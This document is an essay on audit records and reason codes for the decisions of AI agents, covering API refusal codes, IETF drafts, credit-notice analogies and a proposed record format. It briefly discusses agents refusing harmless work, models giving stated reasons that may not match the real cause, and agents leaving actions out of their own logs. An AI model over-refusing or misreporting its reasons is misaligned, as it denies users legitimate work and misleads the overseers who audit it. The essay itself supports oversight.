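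Finally, lenders have to keep the records long enough for someone to use them. Regulation B requires them to keep consumer applications, the information they used to evaluate them, and copies of the notices for 25 months, or 12 months for most business credit. A lender that knows it is under investigation or being sued must keep the relevant records until the matter ends. The 25-month period used to cover the two years applicants had to sue, but since 2010 they have had five years. An applicant who first suspects discrimination in the third year can still sue, but the lender may already have destroyed the approved applicants' files that could be compared with hers.

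In the European database, people can search individual statements for six months and download daily files for 18 months. The Commission then moves the files to its own archive, and the public can access only summary statistics covering five years. These statistics can show trends but hide large changes in individual cases, as the totals did in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated credit files.

A lender that uses a complex model should also keep the model and the program that chose the reasons. If an examiner runs an 18-month-old application through the current version and gets different reasons, she won't know whether the original notice was false or the lender has since updated its model.

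With a saved copy of an AI agent, an auditor could test altered requests as well as repeat the original decision. Suppose the agent refuses 200 of 1,000 requests from the sales department to send files outside the company, and 400 of 1,000 from accounting, and gives "outside recipient" as the reason every time. Its log of completed tasks would show the difference in rates, but accounting may handle more sensitive files, just as one group of borrowers may have had smaller savings. To check, the auditor could swap the department names in a sample of requests, leave the files unchanged, and run each request several times. If the agent still refused the same files about as often, it would have treated the departments alike, but if its refusals changed with the names, the department would be a factor that none of the 600 stated reasons mentioned.

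## What a standard reason list for AI agents would need

To rerun a refused request or compare it with completed ones, an auditor needs a record of what the agent did and why. AI companies' APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses their models, already provide part of this record. They return each reply with a few coded fields about how it ended, and some of those codes stand for refusals.

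### The codes that exist now

Anthropic has the most detailed codes of the large AI companies compared here. When a safety classifier refuses a request, its explanation can come with one of five policy categories, listed in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*:

| Category | What the request might involve | Does Anthropic warn that harmless work can trigger it? | Does Anthropic charge if it stops the request before any output? |
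|---|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware or ways to exploit software | Yes | No |
| bio | Dangerous lab methods | Yes | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Developing competing AI models | Yes | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Making the model write out its internal reasoning | No | Yes |
| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy | Yes | No |

The "frontier_llm" code covers the kind of help that Anthropic restricted in June 2026 without telling users, so users can now see a restriction that was hidden. Anthropic defines the last category, a catch-all, as everything outside the other four. It therefore can't overlap with them, as the catch-all in the European Union's moderation database does with its other categories.

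The billing column roughly indicates how reliable each code is, because Anthropic charges only in categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives". But a low volume of false positives can still be a large share of refusals. If the classifier stopped 50 biology requests in a day and 20 were harmless, 40 percent of the refusals would be wrong.

These codes also leave gaps. The category and explanation are both empty when a refusal fits no named category. If the model itself declines, the developer gets ordinary text with no code. Anthropic warns that in Managed Agents, a service for running agents, a refused turn can have the code "end_turn", which normally means the model finished. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* reserves the details field for refusals, so completed requests come with no reason.

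Switching models creates another gap. If a developer has set up a fallback model, a marker in the response records which model declined, which one took over and the category of refusal. For about an hour afterward, the API may send the rest of the conversation straight to the fallback model. Those replies have no marker because no model declined a request, so the developer has to check the usage data to see that a different model answered.

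According to its reference, OpenAI's API spreads refusal information over several fields. One field is reserved for the model's refusal, but it holds only free text. Another can contain "content_filter" as the reason a response is incomplete. For agents that operate a computer, the API can return safety checks with a code and a message, and it keeps a list of the checks the developer acknowledged. An auditor could use that list to find actions that went ahead after a warning.

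The error code "cyber_policy" in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* can mean that OpenAI has suspended access because of earlier requests or, for some customers, that a single request looked suspicious. If a company doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, one person's requests can get the whole company suspended, and a colleague with a harmless question would then see the same code.

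Google Cloud lists codes for possible safety violations, copyright violations, prohibited content, sensitive personal information and forbidden terms. It also lists "OTHER" and "MODEL_ARMOR", which identifies the product that blocked the response but not the problem. A second list, in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, covers blocked prompts and pairs codes with the type of filter behind them. It also includes an "other" code and one for an unspecified reason.

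Companies often build agents with a framework, ready-made software that connects a model to its tools. One framework, Strands Agents, has separate *StopReason* codes for a content filter, a guardrail policy, a refusal by a classifier and a pause for human input. Anthropic's agent toolkit has codes for reaching a limit on turns or spending. Developers can therefore tell an agent that refused from one that reached its spending limit.

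Codes can lose detail as they pass from one program to another. *language_models*, a change to the Zed code editor, made the editor treat five of Google's block codes as the same refusal. This was still an improvement, because users had previously received no feedback.

In the forum post *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool*, a developer describes a research agent that a content filter stopped. He could find nothing in the files that might have triggered the filter, and asked how to check. One post doesn't show how common the problem is, but the reason code didn't help him because it didn't identify what had triggered the filter.

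### Proposals for fuller records

Card payments already use standard reason codes. When a bank declines a card, the merchant receives a short code, such as 51 for insufficient funds or 54 for an expired card. Another code, 05 ("do not honor"), gives the merchant no reason.

In 2026, several engineers proposed decision records for agents in drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. Individuals can submit drafts, and each draft is valid for at most six months, so these proposals are a long way from being standards.

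*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) proposes a program that decides whether an agent may take each action. The software around the agent submits each proposed action to this program and receives a verdict with exactly one reason code. The twelve standard codes include "default_deny" (no policy exists for this type of action), "budget_exhausted" and "tier_confirm" (a person must approve). Approvals also get a code, whereas credit notices give reasons only for adverse decisions.

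In Saha's payment example, an agent asks to transfer €4,000. The company normally lets agents make transfers within a budget, but a stricter rule applies to this transfer because of its effects. The program returns "effect_floor" and asks for human approval. After someone approves, the program evaluates the transfer again, because the emergency stop might have come on since the first check. It then permits the transfer with a deadline, and the software has to report what happened.

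The best part of the proposal is its rule that every log entry must identify the version of the policy that produced it. The company must also keep old policies for as long as it keeps the entries that refer to them. Otherwise an operator could loosen a rule, let the agent act and then restore the rule without leaving a trace. In Saha's own software, recording the policy added about 0.02 milliseconds to a process that took 0.49 milliseconds, so speed is not a good reason to leave it out.

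The codes themselves are less impressive. The code for an ordinary approval is "passed", which would fit the bookkeeper's fake invoice as well as a real one. Each verdict also gets only one code, so readers can't see a second reason that would have been enough by itself.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) allows several denial codes at once, which fixes the second problem. Most of its nine suggested codes cover security issues, such as a missing permission or a revoked agent. None would fit a denial involving a file that contains someone's bank details, so a company would have to add its own. The paper also requires the software to log a denial before the action could have happened, because a log written afterward doesn't prove that a check stopped anything.

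Many systems log only actions, so they keep no record of refusals. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026) proposes logging the decision instead. It reports, without giving figures, that denials are the records people most often need and least often keep. Lenders that write reasons only on request have a similar gap in their files.

In *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, Sato (2026) proposes that an agent declare its reasoning and confidence before each action. In an earlier version, Sato also proposed that a denial list the actions still available, which would help a user more than a reason code alone. Birkholz and Heldt (2026) instead propose recording the whole session, including messages, tool calls and reasoning. This would give an auditor far more information, but someone would have to sort the refusals by reason before the auditor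 could count them.

Work on a common format has barely started. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) was revised in September but is still an individual draft. The request for a meeting on the subject, IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, lists a data model for records among the things still needed. Agreement could be hard to reach. At a related session on agent communication, participants supported forming a working group but not its proposed scope, according to IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*.

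### A record with seven fields

A useful record needs a code and enough information to test it. Each field below addresses a problem that lenders, applicants or examiners have already had:

| Field | What to record | Lesson from credit |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the user asked for and what the agent did | A lender can't tell a counteroffer from an approval without comparing the two. |
| Component that decided | The permission check, filter, model or person | Reasons for a denial must come from the stage that the applicant failed. |
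| Rule and version | The rule, model, settings and code list in force | An examiner who reruns an old application on a new model can't tell a false notice from an update. |
| Triggering fact | The fact that met the rule, named as narrowly as the system tested it | A lender that scores bank references separately must name them separately. |
| Evidence | The result of the check and where to find the data | "Insufficient collateral" is impossible to test without the applicant's file. |
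| What would change the outcome | A change that someone has tested, kept apart from the reason | The reasons for a denial often make bad advice. |
| Route of appeal | A person who can correct the fact or make an exception | The standard credit form names a federal agency, but nobody who would reconsider the application. |

The version field has to identify the list of codes and the model as well as the text of the rule. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* lists three refusal categories, while the current documentation lists five, so an auditor comparing refusals over time might mistake a new code for a new kind of behavior. Classifiers also vary by model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifier for frontier AI development applies to Opus 5.5 but not to Opus 5.

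Google's *Safety settings* explains that developers can choose how readily Google's filters block each type of content. So two companies could send the same prompt to the same model and get different results, and an auditor would need both companies' settings to know why.

An appeal is only useful if someone can reverse the decision. A customer who thinks OpenAI has wrongly limited its access for cybersecurity reasons can contact support. But OpenAI currently can't unblock an individual user's identifier, according to its *Safety checks*. For repeated mistaken blocks, OpenAI asks for the exact message, model, time and request ID in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. An agent could put all of this in the record automatically, so the user would only have to explain why the block was wrong.

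#### A file the agent didn't send

Suppose a support worker at an appliance company asks its agent to email a customer's file to a repair firm. The company lets the agent send files with bank details only to firms on an approved list. This file contains a bank account number, and the firm isn't on the list. A poor code would be "data protection". A good one would be "bank details, unapproved recipient", with this record behind it:

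| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Asked to email customer file 2210 to a repair firm; sent nothing |
| Component that decided | Outgoing-mail check, after the model tried to send the file |
| Rule and version | Customer data rule 4, version 7; approved list of March 3; code list version 2 |
| Triggering fact | Recipient not on the list, and a bank account number on page 3 |
| Evidence | Results of both checks; restricted copy of the email and file |
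| What would change the outcome | Removing page 3 (worked in 5 of 5 test runs), or adding the firm to the list |
| Route of appeal | Customer data manager |

"Data protection" fits almost any refusal that involves a customer, so an auditor would struggle to disprove it. With the better code, she can start by looking up two facts. If the number on page 3 turns out to be an order number, the code accurately describes the check's result, but that result is wrong.

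She can then rerun the request in a copy of the system, once without the account number and once with an approved recipient. Both emails should go through. A third run, with only some harmless text removed, should still fail.

She should also search some of the files the agent did send, rather than rely on the log alone. Suppose she finds 12 that went to unapproved firms with bank details inside. Either someone granted exceptions or the check missed the account numbers. The log might not show the misses, because the check would have recorded that those files contained no bank details.

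#### A refund the agent approved

Now suppose a customer of the same company asks for $180 back because a coffee machine arrived broken, and attaches a photo. The agent may pay if the order is less than 30 days old, the amount is at most $200, nobody has already refunded the order, the photo shows damage and the day's refunds stay within $2,000. "Passed" would be a poor code. "Damaged on arrival, photo judged by model" would be a good one:

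| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Asked to refund $180 for order 7731; refunded $180 |
| Component that decided | Rules program for the date, amounts and earlier refunds; language model for the photo |
| Rule and version | Refund rule 2, version 5; model version; code list version 2 |
| Triggering fact | Order 12 days old; no earlier refund; $1,460 already refunded that day; photo shows a cracked tank |
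| Evidence | Order record, refund log and photo; nobody checked whether the photo had been used before |
| What would change the outcome | Failing any one of the five conditions |
| Route of appeal | Refunds manager, who can stop the payment until 5 p.m. |

The auditor can check four of the five conditions with a calendar and a calculator. The refund would have brought the day's total to $1,640, which is within the limit. To check this, she needs the saved figure of $1,460 for the amount already paid out that day, because the agent would have rejected the same refund if it had already paid out $1,900.

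The photo requires a different test, in which she replaces it with a picture of an undamaged machine and reruns the request several times. If the agent still pays, the photo had little to do with the decision, even if the agent's reason code refers to it.

An approval like this one is easier to test than a refusal with two sufficient grounds, because breaking any one of its conditions should reverse the decision.

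The note about what nobody checked may be the most valuable part of the record. A thief could send the same photo with ten different orders, and all ten approvals would have an accurate reason code. An auditor who read the note would know what still needed checking.

### Who should assign the code

In the file example, the outgoing-mail check should assign the code, because it stopped the email. Its code comes from the same calculation as the decision, much as a lender's reason code comes from a scorecard. This makes the code as faithful as possible to the actual reason, but the check can report only what it tested. A classifier trained to recognize dangerous biology requests can return "bio", but it may have no record of which sentence led to that result.

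A code can also give the true reason for a refusal and still be wrong about the user. If a harmless lab question triggers Anthropic's biology classifier, "bio" is the true reason for the refusal. The code should use wording such as "biology classifier triggered", which is more accurate than "dangerous biology request" and less insulting to a scientist.

The model has to supply the reason when it made the judgment itself, as with the photo. It has access to more of the context than a filter does, but its reason is generated text and may not match what caused the decision. Sato argues that logging the agent's declared intent before the action makes it "structurally impossible" to fabricate an intent afterward. That would stop an agent from changing its stated intent once the result is known. But a model can still write a false reason in advance, so the auditor has to remove the cited fact and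 check whether the decision changes.

A third option is to have a separate classifier read the agent's reply and choose a code. This gives consistent labels, which help in comparing models from different companies. GPT-5.5 was the classifier in Li and colleagues' study, and its choices matched the researchers' about 94 percent of the time.

However, the classifier labels what the agent wrote, so it repeats any false reason in the reply. Suppose an agent's stated reasons are right 80 percent of the time and the classifier sorts 94 percent of all stated reasons correctly. If the errors are independent and never cancel out, only about 75 percent of the codes will match the real reason. An auditor who saw only the 94 percent figure would trust the codes too much.

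It makes most sense for the component that stopped or allowed the action to assign the code. If the model also gives an explanation, the software can store it in a separate field labeled as the model's own account. Saha similarly treats the agent's rationale as evidence that can't influence the verdict. Otherwise an agent could get permission by writing the right words. The separate classifier would then be most useful for sorting old replies that have no codes.

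Who writes the log also matters. Sharif points out that an agent that records its own actions could leave some out, and recommends an independent recorder for better-secured systems. Bradley B would have each record state whether the program that wrote it also enforces the decision. If the program only gives advice, a log entry that reads "denied" doesn't prove that the agent stopped.

### Objections to a standard list

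#### Agents do too many different things

Reason codes for AI agents only have to describe the grounds for decisions, which vary much less than the tasks. Lenders mostly decide whether to lend money, while an agent may write code, book flights and answer complaints on the same day, so no list could cover every task. Many of these tasks can share a code. "Budget exhausted" applies equally to flights, advertising and computing time, and a missing permission is the same problem in a mailbox and a payroll system.

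A short shared list could cover such grounds, and each company could add codes for its own rules. Saha and Sharif both allow these private codes, marked by a prefix. Saha would also have an expert check that a proposed standard code doesn't duplicate an existing one, which might prevent overlaps like those in the European Union's database.

The objection still has some force, because many of the most interesting refusals would use private codes, which aren't comparable between companies. If the shared list covered only budgets, permissions and security, outsiders could compare how often agents ran out of money but not how often they refused legitimate medical questions.

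#### People will just tick boxes

An agent could send stock phrases like the one in GMAC's letter to Terry Fischl thousands of times a day.

Requiring a fact and evidence with every code makes wrong codes easier to catch. An agent that selects "Bank details, unapproved recipient" would also have to record where the bank details are. If they aren't there, anyone with access to the file can see that the code is wrong. A company could treat a code without a checkable fact as an error in the log, just as it would a missing date.

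Someone then has to check a small random sample of the records. If 5 percent of an agent's codes were wrong, a sample of 60 would include at least one wrong code about 95 percent of the time. A sample that small wouldn't give a precise error rate, but it would be enough to show that the company should look further.

#### Full records expose private information

The hardest objection to answer is that the auditor needs the customer file to test the decision about it, so the company would have to keep another copy of the bank details it was trying to protect.

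Sharif proposes storing a hash instead of the data. A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that her file is the one the agent saw. But she can't find a bank account number in a hash, so she could verify that the file is genuine but not test the reason.

Hashes also protect short entries poorly. A field that contains only a refund amount below $1,000 has 100,000 possible values, counting in whole cents. Anyone with the log could hash them all and find the match almost instantly. The company could prevent this by mixing a secret value into each hash.

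Sharif would let companies keep the original data in a separate system with restricted access, linked to the log by a record number. The user could then see a general reason, while an auditor could open the full file. When a customer has a right to have data deleted, the company would erase the contents and leave an entry recording the deletion. The auditor would know that a decision had been made but could no longer check it.

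A company could reduce the risk by keeping fewer full copies. It might store the contents behind every decision for 90 days, then keep only disputed cases and a random 5 percent of the rest. The sample would have to include completed actions as well as refusals, and someone outside the team that runs the agent should choose it. An auditor could still estimate how often the codes were wrong. But if a person first suspected unfair treatment a year later, the records most like her own would probably be gone, as can happen with credit files.

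#### A true code doesn't make the rule right

A refusal can be silly even when the agent's code is true and specific and the evidence is complete. The repair firm, for example, might have worked for the company for ten years without anyone bothering to add it to the approved list. Perfect records would not have made the blind refusals in Pattison and colleagues' study any fairer either.

The objection is correct, but it isn't a reason to do without codes. Someone who wants to change a bad rule first has to know which rule it is. Cherry could challenge Amoco's use of her neighborhood because the company's letter mentioned it.

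Records can also help a company find bad rules before anyone sues. Suppose managers reverse 35 of 50 appealed refusals under the customer data rule, but only 5 of 50 under another rule. The company should probably review the customer data rule first, although, as with appeals to online platforms, this doesn't mean that 70 percent of all refusals under that rule were wrong. Each rule therefore needs an owner with the power to change it. That person has to decide whether the rule is justified, because a reason code can't settle that question.

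### Where codes work and where they don't

Codes work best when two people who had the rule and the facts would reach the same decision without using much judgment. The more judgment a decision requires, the more the record needs a written explanation:

| Type of record | Suitable decisions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code and fact | Permissions, spending limits, approved lists, duplicate requests | "Daily limit reached: $2,000 of $2,000 spent" |
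| Code and a sentence | Judgments about content, partial compliance | "Left out three pages: they appear to describe a medical condition" |
| Mostly free text | Conflicting instructions, exceptions, situations nobody planned for | An account of why the agent followed the manager's instruction over the customer's |

Partial compliance needs at least a sentence of explanation because the user has to know what is missing. With only a code for "partly completed", the support worker would know to check the attachment, but not which pages to look for.

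Even free-text records should have a broad code, such as "conflicting instructions", so that an auditor can find them, count them and read a sample. If the same explanation keeps appearing, the company can write a narrower code for it and test whether different people apply it to the same cases. If they don't, the explanation should stay in free text, because a count of inconsistent codes would be worse than no count.
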